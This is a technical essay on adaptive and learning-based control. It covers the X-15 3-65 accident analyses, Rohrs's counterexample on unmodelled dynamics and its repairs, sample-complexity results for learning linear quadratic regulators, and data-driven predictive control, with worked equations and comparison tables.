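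The simulated accident also differs from the recorded one. An 80% loss in one surface is enough to crash the simulated aircraft, but Thompson and Welsh describe noise that lowered the gains and disabled the automatic rockets, and no such loss. Dydek and colleagues wrote that no recorded flight data were available and worked from radio transcripts, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight in 1970. Adams recovered from the spin before the fatal oscillation started, but the simulated aircraft never recovers. The simulated gain circuit does oscillate, but Dydek shows this between 250 and 275 seconds, when he estimates the model may no longer be accurate.

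### What the first model left out

Dydek and colleagues limited the travel of each simulated surface to 30 degrees either way, but their paper and the thesis give no limit on how fast it could move. At 26 degrees per second, the real tail surfaces took more than three-quarters of a second to move 20 degrees. The simulated ones had a natural frequency of 90 Hz and would settle in about a hundredth of a second.

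| Part | On the aircraft | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of tail surfaces | At most 26 degrees per second | No limit given |
| Rate gyroscopes | Yaw signal cut off above 20 degrees per second | Sensor dynamics neglected |
| Filter against tail vibration | Present, and added lag | Omitted |
| Servo | Could outrun the surfaces | A fixed gain |
| Steering rockets | Depended on the adaptive gain | Not among the controls |

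The redesigned controller's equations also limit only the size of each command. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) developed the work further and again described a controller that accommodates "actuator magnitude saturation". The IEEE Control Systems Society gave the 2010 paper its magazine's outstanding paper award in 2011.

A speed limit matters because it adds delay, and the delay depends on the size of the command. Suppose the command is a sine wave that swings $A$ degrees either way, too fast for the surface to follow. The surface moves at full speed all the time and reverses only when it meets the command coming back. Its path is a triangular wave with a smaller peak, $p$, and it lags the command by

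$$\phi = \arccos(p/A)$$

In the X-15's final oscillation, $p$ was 10 degrees and each cycle took about 1.5 seconds. If the command had swung 20 degrees either way, the surface would have lagged it by 60 degrees of a cycle, which is the entire phase margin guaranteed for an ideal linear quadratic regulator. A command of 5 degrees either way at the same frequency never requires the surface to move faster than about 20 degrees per second, so the speed limit adds no lag.

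A loop can therefore be stable for small movements and unstable after a large one. As the oscillation grows, the surfaces reach their maximum speed and cannot respond any more strongly, so the oscillation can continue at a fixed size, which engineers call a limit cycle. NASA had seen one on each of the two earlier flights and recognized it by the sawtooth shape of the recorded movements.

### The second explanation: filters that ignored the speed limit

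NASA reopened the case in 2014. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) addressed the remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed and how they had interacted with the people involved. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the MH-96, and covered the electrical and instrument failures as well as the adaptive controller.

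In a further analysis in 2017, Orr and colleagues concluded that the oscillation came from the controller's fixed filters, not from adaptation. The filters' designers had not allowed for how the actuator behaves at its rate limit.

NASA's 1971 report makes this plausible. Late in development, engineers discovered that the controller could make the tail vibrate, so they added a deep filter to block the vibration frequencies. The filter introduced so much lag that it caused limit cycles of its own. The engineers compromised on a shallower filter and a lower range of gains. Any lag from the surfaces moving at full speed would add to the lag that remained.

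Adaptation still seems to have played some part in the accident as a whole. Thompson and Welsh listed several changes that would have prevented the final instability, such as faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. But they insisted that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to cope with practical compromises like slow actuators and shared surfaces. Barshi and colleagues concluded that structural loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft, and listed the design of the adaptive gain among the contributing factors. They also thought that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96. This doesn't settle the dispute, since disengaging it would have removed both the filters and the adaptive gain. A better test would be to repeat the dive with the same filters and the gain held at its proper value. If the oscillation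 still developed, that would show that adaptation didn't cause it, though adaptation could still be blamed for switching off the rockets three minutes earlier.

Barshi and colleagues instead attributed the crash mainly to managers not requiring environmental tests of the experiment that arced, and to neither the aircraft nor ground control alerting Adams to the control problems when the signs appeared. They judged that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at that point.

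### The estimated gain and the structure around it

The estimated gain was wrong twice on the last flight, too low above the atmosphere and too high after the spin. Both errors came from a rule that people had specified. The MH-96 treated oscillation in one frequency band as a sign of too much gain, and its absence as a sign of too little. Above the atmosphere, the system mistook electrical noise for this oscillation and set the gain too low. After the spin, the saturated electronics kept the oscillation out of the band, so the gain stayed too high. People had also specified the rule that used the gain to decide when the air was thin, and that rule turned a harmless error in the estimate into a loss of steering.

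The MH-96 could correct a parametric mismatch, such as a change in the force of the tail, by changing the gain $K$, but no value of $K$ could make the control surfaces move faster. A lower gain might have kept the surfaces away from their speed limit, but the controller did not represent that limit and, with its oscillation signal hidden, could not detect that it should reduce the gain.

The redesign by Dydek and colleagues also handles a parametric mismatch well, and that is the kind of mismatch they simulated. It relies on more hand-specified knowledge than the MH-96 did, because its regulator comes from a detailed aerodynamic model. But its proof covers limits on how far the control surfaces can move, not how fast, and in the recorded accident the surfaces had reached their speed limit.

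Two of the three later worked on the missing limit. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) note in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* that designers often consider limits on travel but ignore limits on speed. Their controller filters each command to keep it within both limits. The filter adds lag, so they redesigned the adaptive law to account for it. In their simulations, a similar adaptive controller that ignored the limits became unstable, even though it had a stability proof. The new guarantee covers linear plants whose unknown parameters are constant and lie within known bounds, and the designer still has to supply the speed limit.

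## Rohrs's counterexample: adaptive controllers and dynamics left out of the model

By 1980, control theorists could prove that certain adaptive controllers were stable, which nobody had done for the X-15's MH-96. The proofs assumed that the designer had the right equations for the plant and lacked only the numbers in them. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and three colleagues simulated cases where the equations left out some of the plant's dynamics, and the gains kept changing until the system became unstable.

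### Following a reference model

In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how the plant should respond, and the controller adjusts its own gains to make the plant respond that way. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used a simple plant and a faster reference model:

$$\dot y = -y + 2u,\qquad \dot y_m = -3y_m + 3r$$

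Here $u$ is the input, $y$ the plant's output, $r$ the command and $y_m$ the output the designer wants. The controller sets $u = k_y y + k_r r$. With $k_y=-1$ and $k_r=1.5$ the plant would behave exactly like the reference model, but a designer who doesn't know the plant's numbers can't calculate those gains. Instead, each gain changes in proportion to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies:

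$$\dot k_y = -e\,y,\qquad \dot k_r=-e\,r,\qquad e=y-y_m$$

If the output is too high while the command is positive, for example, $k_r$ falls.

An older law, the MIT rule of 1958, moved the gains in whichever direction reduced the squared error. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, it could cause instability if there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gains. Researchers then began to derive the law from a stability proof. For the plant above, the proof adds up the squared errors in the output and the gains:

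$$V=\tfrac12 e^2+(k_y+1)^2+(k_r-1.5)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \dot V=-3e^2$$

Since $V$ never increases, the error and both gains stay bounded for any starting values, and the error goes to zero for any bounded command. The designer needs to know only that the plant's gain is positive. The proof does not guarantee that the gains will reach $-1$ and $1.5$, which also requires a sufficiently varied command.

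The calculation works because the plant really is first-order. The general proofs of the 1970s required an upper bound on the plant's order, the number of state variables in its equations. They also required the plant's exact relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears directly. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives similar assumptions for controllers that act in discrete steps, with an exactly known delay in place of the relative degree. In *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs objected that real plants always have small delays and fast dynamics outside the model, so no upper bound on their order exists.

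### The plant in the simulations

Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a plant with two extra state variables. In the usual notation, where $s$ stands for differentiation, it is

$$y=\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u$$

The first factor is the plant in the model. The second settles about 15 times faster, and it passes slow signals almost unchanged but delays fast ones.

With $k_y$ fixed and the adaptation turned off, the first-order model predicts stability for every $k_y$ below 0.5. The third-order plant has the characteristic polynomial $s^3+31s^2+259s+229-458k_y$, so it is stable only if $k_y$ is between about $-17$ and 0.5. The adaptive law does not account for the lower limit.

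### Why the gains drift

Suppose that the output contains a sine wave $c\sin\omega t$ and the error contains one of the same frequency, $a\sin(\omega t+\phi)$. The adjustment law multiplies them:

$$ac\,\sin(\omega t)\sin(\omega t+\phi)=\tfrac12 ac\cos\phi-\tfrac12 ac\cos(2\omega t+\phi)$$

The second term averages to zero. The first is constant and the law integrates it, so the gain moves by $\tfrac12 ac\,t\cos\phi$ in $t$ seconds even if the error never grows. Rohrs and colleagues said that the adjustment mechanism has infinite gain, because the ratio of its output to its input has no upper bound. They found the same sequence of multiplying, integrating and multiplying again in all the adaptive algorithms they examined, including discrete-time ones such as the self-tuning regulator.

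A constant disturbance has the same effect, and the arithmetic is simpler. If the command is zero and a constant offset $d$ is added to the measured output, the error equals the measurement, $z$, because the desired output is zero. The law becomes $\dot k_y=-z^2$, which is never positive. As $k_y$ falls, the controller suppresses the offset better, leaving $z=d/(1-2k_y)$, but $z$ never reaches zero, so $k_y$ never stops falling. On a first-order plant this would only make the loop faster, but on the third-order plant the loop becomes unstable once $k_y$ passes $-17$. Integrating the equation from the starting value of $-0.65$ shows that this takes roughly $7{,}200/d^2$ seconds, which is about 800 seconds for an offset of 3 and about eight days for an offset of 0.1. A smaller offset therefore delays the instability but does not prevent it, as long as the offset persists.

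At some frequencies the system fails much sooner because of phase lag. A first-order plant never delays a sine wave by more than 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle, so the feedback always opposes the error to some extent. The stability proofs relied on this property, which makes even unlimited gain harmless. The two fast states add more delay, and at 16.1 radians per second the total reaches 180 degrees, so the correction reinforces the error. The larger error moves the gains faster, which makes the wrong correction larger still.

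### What happened in the simulations

Rohrs and colleagues started each run at $k_y=-0.65$ and $k_r=1.14$, which would be stable if fixed.

| Command | Disturbance in the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| $0.3+2\sin 8t$ | None | No instability |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable within about 70 seconds |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Slow drift, unstable within 560 seconds |
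| 0 | 3 | Slow drift, unstable within 1,120 seconds |

In the first run, the output grew out of control while the gains were still well inside the range that would be stable if fixed. A command at 8 radians per second, where the phase lag is only 133 degrees, did no harm, but a disturbance at that frequency still made $k_y$ drift. The output seemed to have settled into a small steady oscillation, so anyone watching only the output would have had little warning. In a further run, Rohrs and colleagues made the fast dynamics less damped and cut the disturbance to a fifth of its size, and the system became unstable in about the same time.

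Some of the simulations in Rohrs's thesis contained errors. The team corrected them after two other researchers pointed them out, according to a 1983 version of the paper. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues repeated the fourth run in the table and also found instability within 500 seconds (*Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, 2009).

In the 1983 version, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. By 1985 they had softened this conclusion and accepted the algorithms where a known stable backup controller, or some other safety net, could take over.

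### Åström's explanation

The journal followed the 1985 paper with a one-page commentary by Karl Åström, one of the inventors of the self-tuning regulator. He welcomed the challenge to what he called "the adaptive establishment" but thought that infinite gain was only part of the explanation and that the trouble began with a command that carried too little information.

A signal is persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough ways to determine all the unknown parameters. A constant command can determine only one, and this controller adjusts two. If the command is constant, the plant settles at the right output for any pair of gains satisfying

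$$k_r=0.5-k_y$$

The ideal gains, $-1$ and $1.5$, lie on this line, but so do $-20$ and $20.5$, which make the real plant unstable. The error doesn't distinguish between points on the line, so a disturbance can push the gains along it. A sine-wave command would hold the gains in place because it can determine two parameters. Åström added that its frequency had to be low enough to avoid the unmodelled dynamics and its amplitude large enough to outweigh high-frequency noise. If the command could not meet these conditions, the controller could add its own test signals or stop adapting, following what he called the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

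This explains the slow drift well. It explains the first run only if the condition on frequency is included, because the command in that run contained a sine wave and met the usual definition of sufficient excitation. Rohrs and colleagues made this point themselves, and warned that even with an exciting command, the model error the system can tolerate "may be extremely small". Both sides therefore agreed that the excitation had to be at low frequencies, a condition the 1970s proofs did not include.

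In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He also discusses other failures, including that of the MIT rule, and argues that engineers need explanations and remedies for all these failures before they can trust the technology.

### Repairs, and the knowledge each one needs

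Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the repairs into those that keep the adjustment law but require a persistently exciting command, and those that change the law. To use the first kind, the designer must control the command, know how many parameters it has to determine, and know roughly where the fast dynamics begin. The constant test signals might also bother passengers on an airliner.

A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold. In the constant-offset example, a threshold of 0.1 would stop $k_y$ at $-14.5$ for an offset of 3, but an offset of 4 would still take it past $-17$. So the designer needs a bound on the disturbance and must accept errors smaller than the threshold.

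Leakage pulls each gain back towards zero, for example by changing the law to $\dot k_y=-ey-\sigma k_y$. With $\sigma=0.001$, an offset of 3 would leave $k_y$ at about $-13$, while an offset of 5 would again take it past $-17$. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011), in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, explain that if the model's structure is right, the disturbance need only be bounded, and the designer doesn't have to know the bound. The guarantee is weaker when fast dynamics are present. The modified law in *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984) guarantees only a region of attraction, a set of starting conditions from which the signals converge. Leakage also pulls correct gains towards zero. One variant reduces this effect by acting only on gains above an expected maximum, which the designer must supply.

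Normalisation divides the adjustment by a measure of signal size, so that large signals cannot change the gains too quickly. It slows the drift in the offset example but does not stop it, so designers usually combine it with leakage or a limit on the gains. The usual proofs assume that the fast dynamics are small relative to the signals and die away at some known minimum rate.

Projection limits the gains directly. The law works as before until a gain reaches a preset boundary, then stops it there. The designer needs bounds on the plant's parameters to be sure the right gains are inside the boundary. The boundary must also exclude gains at which the fast dynamics would make the system unstable. Rosa and colleagues note that very wide limits can leave the system unstable and very narrow ones can make it perform badly.

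### Later proofs

Earlier work had shown that an adaptive controller could tolerate some unmodelled dynamics, but the tolerance could be tiny. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) says that the bounds of a general solution from 1988 deteriorate so fast as parameter uncertainty grows that they guarantee only negligible robustness.

Matsutani and colleagues used projection to remove the restriction on the plant's starting conditions, for plants whose states the controller can all measure. Because projection bounds the gains whatever the error does, they could analyse the rest of the system much like a linear one. Their sufficient condition has the form

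$$4\,\beta_m\,\beta_\eta\,\theta_{\max}\,\lambda_{\max}<1$$

where $\beta_\eta$ measures the strength of the fast dynamics relative to how quickly they die away, $\theta_{\max}$ is the limit on the feedback gains, $\lambda_{\max}$ bounds the strength of the actuator, and $\beta_m$ depends on the reference model. The less the designer knows about the right gains, the larger $\theta_{\max}$ must be, and the weaker the fast dynamics have to be. For a pure time delay the condition is stricter still, and essentially requires a plant that is stable without control.

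In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues applied projection to Rohrs's plant. They fixed $k_r$ at 1.5 and limited the size of $k_y$ to 16.7, just inside the stable range. They proved that every signal then stays bounded for any bounded command. With the command from Rohrs's first run, $k_y$ drifted for 1,377.5 seconds before it came close to the limit and stayed there. When they removed the limit, the system became unstable.

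Control can be poor even when the signals stay bounded. With a constant command of 10, the simulated system entered a limit cycle in which $k_y$ repeatedly moved into and out of the region near its limit. The choice of 16.7 also depended on equations for the fast dynamics. The theorem covers a whole class of such dynamics, but an engineer who doesn't know how fast or how well damped they are can't tell whether a real plant belongs to that class.

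For controllers that act in discrete steps, *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that the effect of old disturbances fades exponentially, as it would in a stable linear system. The small-gain theorem then gives a limit on the unmodelled dynamics the controller can tolerate, again for parameters in a set the designer specifies.

Rosa and colleagues tried to rely on less knowledge of the plant. They divided the possible gains into a finite list of controllers and added a supervisor that rejects any controller under which the measured signals fail to shrink enough. In their simulation of Rohrs's example, the supervisor found a stable controller after two switches. It uses no model of the plant, but the proof requires that at least one controller on the list stabilises the plant. The supervisor also has to let a bad controller run for a while before rejecting it,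 and Rosa and colleagues warn that the resulting swings may be too large in practice.

### The same conditions with neural networks

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) extends the self-tuning regulator to a broad class of nonlinear models, including common neural networks. At each step the controller fits the model to all past data, then acts as if the fitted model were exactly right. Li proves that the system stays stable even without persistent excitation, if the true parameters lie in a known bounded set and the plant meets some further conditions, including that the controller can calculate an input to produce any output it needs. The proof still holds if the plant differs from the model by a small enough fraction of the size of the signals. A larger network may fit the plant more closely, but Li notes that it can also reduce the error that the proof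 tolerates. How these effects balance is still an open question.

Without the bounded set, even a perfect fit to the data does not guarantee stability. In Li's example, there is no noise and the model has the right form of equation, which includes a narrow bump at an unknown position. The true bump is at zero and the output starts at 1. At every step, a model with the bump at the current output fits all the earlier data perfectly, because the output has never had that value before. The controller doubles its input to cancel a bump that isn't at that position, and the output grows as $2^t$.

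On Rohrs's plant, fixed gains of $-1$ and $1.5$ would have been stable, and $k_y$ could have been 17 times larger before the system became unstable. The adaptive controller started near those values, but the adjustment law that the proof had justified moved it away from them. The proof was valid for a first-order plant, where a very negative $k_y$ is harmless. Learning parameters within a model whose structure is wrong can therefore make a stable controller unstable, even if learning them within the right structure is provably safe. The repairs prevent this only if someone supplies information that the adjustment law doesn't estimate, such as the size of the disturbances, the range of the right gains or the speed of the missing dynamics.

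## Controlling a linear system whose equations are estimated from data

Rohrs's controllers kept changing their gains while they ran the plant. A more cautious approach is to experiment first, fit a model, work out how wrong the model could be, and only then design a fixed controller. For linear plants, theorists have proved how much data this takes. Their plants have the form

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

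where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the input and $w_t$ random noise. If the designer knows the matrices $A$ and $B$, the linear quadratic regulator follows from the Riccati equation. Here the designer has to estimate both matrices from data, but people still specify the form of the equation.

### Fit, bound the error, then design

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) presents a three-step method called Coarse-ID control, where ID stands for identification.

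The first is least squares. The designer runs $N$ experiments, each time starting the plant at zero, feeding it random inputs for $T$ steps and recording the states. The estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are the matrices that predict each next state with the smallest total squared error. The random inputs provide the persistent excitation that Rohrs's constant commands lacked, and restarting keeps the state of an unstable plant from growing without bound.

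The second step is to find two numbers, $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, that very probably exceed the sizes of the errors in $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, where the size of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. The third is to design a controller that stabilizes every plant within those distances of the estimate. This is robust control with an uncertainty set whose size comes from data.

### How many experiments the proof needs

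For a plant with $n$ states and $p$ inputs, the first proposition of Dean and colleagues requires at least $8(n+p)+16\ln(4/\delta)$ experiments. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in $\hat B$ then satisfies

$$\|\hat B-B\|\le 16\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\ln(36/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma_u^2$ that of the random inputs. Take three states, three inputs, equal variances and $\delta=0.05$. The minimum is $48+70.1$, so 119 experiments, and the bound is

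$$16\sqrt{\frac{9\times 6.58}{N}}\approx\frac{123}{\sqrt N}$$

After 119 experiments, this guarantees only that the error is below about 11, which is useless if the entries of $B$ are around 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 1.5 million experiments.

The bound on $A$ has the same form, but is divided by a measure of how far the inputs and noise move the state in the direction that is hardest to excite. An unstable plant is easier to estimate because it amplifies whatever enters it. Dean and colleagues point out that such plants are hard to control, while heavily damped plants are easy to control but hard to estimate.

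The bound's constants are a bigger problem than its growth rate. Needing a number of experiments proportional to $n+p$ looks like the best possible, since the example has 18 unknown numbers and each experiment supplies three measurements. The first proposition has to hold before anyone has seen the data, whereas a second one uses the recorded states and inputs. In the same example, the second gives an error bound of roughly $6.6/\sqrt N$ for $B$, so reaching 0.1 takes about 4,400 experiments. Both propositions need independent samples, so the designer can use only one step from each experiment.

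Dean and colleagues therefore use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, for their own designs. They treat the fitted model as the true plant, simulate a new set of experiments from it, and fit a second model to the simulated data. They repeat this 2,000 times, record how far each refitted model lies from the original fitted model, and use the 95th percentile of those distances as the error bound. The method uses every step of every experiment, and in their tests its bounds were about twice the true errors.

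These bounds have only approximate coverage, and Dean and colleagues recommend the proved bounds instead for "mission critical systems". So designers who most need a proof may have to run by far the most experiments, unless they can supply some knowledge of the system another way.

### Why designing for the estimate can fail

Certainty equivalence means designing the controller as if the estimated model were exactly right. A plant with one state shows how this can go wrong. Let the true plant be $x_{t+1}=1.024x_t+u_t$, which grows by 2.4% per step without control, and let the objective weight control effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviation. Suppose the coefficient 1.024 is estimated as 0.99. In the estimated model the state shrinks without control, so the optimal controller applies only a small correction, $u_t=-0.023x_t$. On the true plant, this controller multiplies the state by $1.024-0.023=1.001$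 at each step, so the state still grows.

For the robust design, suppose the error bounds are 0.05 on both numbers. A controller $u=-kx$ is stable for the whole set if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B k}{1-|\hat a-\hat b k|}<1$$

This is the small-gain test, with the size of the model error in the numerator. With $\hat a=0.99$ and $\hat b=1$, the test requires $k$ to be above 0.042. The true plant then multiplies the state by at most 0.982 at each step, so deviations shrink toward zero. If the error bounds are too large, no $k$ passes the test, and the designer learns that there is not enough data.

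With several states, finding the controller with the best worst-case cost is computationally intractable. Dean and colleagues minimise an upper limit on that cost instead. They search over the ways the state and input could respond to a disturbance, which turns most of the problem into a convex one that standard software can solve, and then work back to the controller. They prove that the resulting cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most

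$$5\,(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\|K_\star\|)\,M$$

where $K_\star$ is the ideal gain and $M$ is the most that the ideal loop amplifies a disturbance. The result applies only if this fraction is at most 1, which means that the cost no more than doubles. For the plant in their simulation, $K_\star$ has size 0.063 and $M$ is about 32. With the error bounds from the first proposition, reaching that point would take about 48 million experiments.

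### The simulation

That plant has three states. Each would grow by 1% per step by itself, receives 1% of its neighbours' values, and has its own input. Without control, the fastest-growing combination of states doubles about every 29 steps. Each experiment lasted six steps, and Dean and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times for each number of experiments.

After 60 experiments, about half the number at which the first proposition begins to apply, certainty equivalence stabilised the plant in roughly 80 of the 100 repeats. In the other 20 or so, the user had no warning from the design procedure. These failures are unsurprising because the standard error of each entry in $A$ is about 0.024 after 60 experiments, and an error of 0.034 was enough to cause instability in the one-state example.

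The robust design found stabilising controllers with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed to work reliably. When the uncertainty was too large, it returned an infeasibility result instead of a controller. Any controller it returns will stabilise the plant if the error bounds are correct.

When certainty equivalence worked, it often achieved a lower cost than the controllers with this protection. Much of the difference arose because those controllers guarded against the worst-case cost as well as against instability. When Dean and colleagues kept the stability condition but minimised the cost on the estimated plant alone, the controllers performed nearly ten times better. Dean and colleagues had no proof of how much data that version needs.

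The test conditions were also favorable, because the plant was linear, the noise was Gaussian with a known variance, sensors measured every state, and every state had its own input.

### When certainty equivalence is the better choice

Three of the same researchers later explained why certainty equivalence did so well when it worked. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* proves that, once the estimation error $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the cost exceeds the optimum by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, whereas the guarantee for the robust design is proportional to $\varepsilon$. A small error in the gain adds very little to the cost because the cost is nearly flat around its minimum.

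Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, ten times as much data cuts the bound on the extra cost tenfold for certainty equivalence. The robust guarantee requires a hundred times as much data for the same reduction. If the controller has to learn while it operates, the total extra cost after a million steps is on the order of 1,000 for certainty equivalence with small random inputs added, and 10,000 for the robust method, ignoring constants and logarithms.

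But $\varepsilon$ must be much smaller before certainty equivalence is guaranteed to stabilise the plant. How much smaller depends on the true $A$ and $B$, which the designer doesn't know. The squared rate also holds if sensors measure only part of the state. This is consistent with Doyle's example, where an actuator 1% stronger than modelled put the loop on the edge of instability, because "small enough" for that plant is below 1%.

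The robust design therefore makes sense while data are scarce, and certainty equivalence once they are plentiful. The robust version that enforces only stability makes this switch automatically. As the error bounds shrink, its stability condition stops affecting the answer, leaving the certainty-equivalent design.

Sometimes even a large model error does no harm. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (Malikopoulos, 2026) gives conditions under which the best input for the model is also the best input for the plant, even though the model predicts the plant's behavior incorrectly. The result assumes no noise and a fixed, finite period of operation.

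### Linear plants that take too long to learn

The bounds so far can grow faster with the size of the plant than they appear to, because they also depend on how easily the inputs can excite each state, which can itself depend on size. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that for some classes of linear plant, the number of samples needed to estimate $A$ at least quadruples with each added state, whatever algorithm the designer uses, so ten more states multiply it by at least a million.

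A designer can often control a plant without knowing all of $A$, so this did not settle whether control is equally hard. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, showed that it can be. They consider plants in which an input may reach some states only by passing through others. Let $\kappa$ be the number of steps before the inputs can affect every state, and let $\mu$, which is below 1, be the weakest coupling allowed along the way. To stabilise every such plant with probability $1-\delta$, any method needs

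$$N\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\sigma_u^2}\left(\frac1\mu\right)^{2\kappa-2}\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\right)^2\ln\frac{1}{3\delta}$$

If the states form a single chain, $\kappa$ equals the number of states. With $\mu=0.5$, inputs of variance 1 and $\delta=0.05$, a three-state system then needs at least 15 samples, a ten-state system about 250,000, and a twenty-state system about 260 billion. Collecting 260 billion samples at a thousand per second would take about eight years.

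The proof compares two plants that differ in one sign. In both, the input enters at the last state in a chain, and each state passes a fraction $\mu$ of its value to the one before it. The first state also keeps its own value from step to step, and noise disturbs it directly. The second state's contribution to the first is added in one plant and subtracted in the other. A controller that stabilises one plant fails on the other, so the designer must find out the sign. With ten states and $\mu=0.5$, an input of size 1 shrinks to about a thousandth by the time it reaches the first state, where the noise has size 1.

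In this example, someone who knew the direction of the push from the wiring could specify it by hand instead of taking at least a quarter of a million measurements to estimate it.

It is less clear how often real plants are like this. In the example, noise enters only the first state and the couplings are weak. Tsiamis and colleagues leave open whether stabilisation can be as hard when noise excites every state or when the couplings are stronger. They also prove that the amount of data required is at most exponential in $\kappa$, so plants whose inputs reach every state quickly are fairly easy to stabilise. The easiest kind has one input per state, like the plant that Dean and colleagues simulated.

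Engineers can also reduce the data needed by changing the system itself. In simulations by Tsiamis and Pappas, adding inputs along a chain until they could affect every state within two steps made the data requirement grow polynomially instead of exponentially with the chain's length. Stronger inputs also reduce the data needed, but their strength may have to grow exponentially with the chain's length.

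Plants can also be too easy to excite. In a chain of integrators, each state accumulates the value of the one before it, so a small exploratory input can cause a very large deviation. Tsiamis and colleagues show that the performance lost by learning while operating can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, even if noise reaches every state.

### Control straight from recorded data

More recent methods do not use $A$ or $B$ explicitly. Most of them build on Willems's lemma, which applies to a linear plant whose behaviour does not change over time and whose inputs can drive it to any state. If the input in one recording varied enough, every possible trajectory of the plant is a weighted sum of stretches of that recording, and every such sum is a possible trajectory.

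Take a plant that follows $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t$, though the user doesn't know this. A recording starts at 0 with an input of 1, and the state becomes 1. The next input is 0, and the state becomes 0.5. Written as (state, input, next state), the two stretches are

$$(0,\,1,\,1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1,\,0,\,0.5)$$

Adding three times the first to four times the second predicts the next state from state 4 with input 3. The sum is $(4,3,5)$, and its last entry matches the plant's next state, $0.5\times4+3=5$.

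Data-enabled predictive control applies this at every step. It looks for weighted sums of the recording that match the most recent measurements, picks the one with the cheapest future, applies the first input and starts again. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated car that has to drive to a target using only measurements of its position. On flat ground, the lemma asks for

$$(1+1)(20+4+2)-1=51$$

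samples, for one input, a horizon of 20 steps, 4 past measurements and 2 states. With far fewer samples, the optimisation had no solution. With 51, the car drove exactly as it did under a predictive controller that used the true model, and more data brought no further improvement.

They then made the ground bumpy, so that the system was no longer linear, and added measurement noise. The controller needed more data to stabilise the car and never quite eliminated the error. With well-chosen penalties on the weights, its performance came close to that of a predictive controller using a hand-specified model that wrongly assumed flat ground.

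Those penalties, called regularisation, stop the weights from fitting the noise. In *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations*, Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky (2021) compared this direct approach with the indirect one, which fits a model first. For linear plants whose behaviour doesn't change over time, they found that the direct method is a relaxed version of the indirect one, and that the penalties carry out an implicit identification step. The direct method therefore still relies on a model, with the recording and the penalties taking the place of the matrices. Someone still has to choose the penalties and know roughly how many states the plant has.

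### What each family of methods needs

Schoellig and colleagues compare the main families of learning-based control by the knowledge each requires from people and the guarantees it can provide. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Method | What people supply | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Linear form, or a list of nonlinear terms | Robust stability; limits respected, always or with a set probability |
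| Neural network model | Architecture, and optionally physical structure | Stability, if designers can bound how sharply the output changes |
| Gaussian process | Expected smoothness and a noise model | Limits respected with a set probability; stability under further conditions |
| Controller gains computed from data | Linear form, or a list of nonlinear terms | Stability, including with noise if its size has a known bound |
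| Data-driven predictive control | A long enough horizon and well-tuned penalties | Stability and limits respected |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward, and a choice of states and actions | None intrinsic |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The same, and optionally some model structure | Safety through added components such as safety filters |
| Imitation learning | An expert to copy | Limits respected, if margins cover the copying error |
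| Automatic tuning of a standard controller | The controller's structure | Whatever that structure guarantees |

For every method except model-free reinforcement learning, the guarantee depends on something people specified, such as the form of the equations, a bound on the noise, or the structure of the controller. This is true even of data-driven predictive control, whose basic version relies on Willems's lemma, which assumes a linear plant. Extensions to nonlinear plants usually require a list of suitable nonlinear terms.

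### Linearity is specified, not learned

The experiment counts in this section all rest on the assumption that the plant is linear. Least squares returns the best linear fit even when the plant is nonlinear, and the bootstrap simulates its extra data from that fit. More data therefore shrinks the error bounds even if the form of the equation is wrong.

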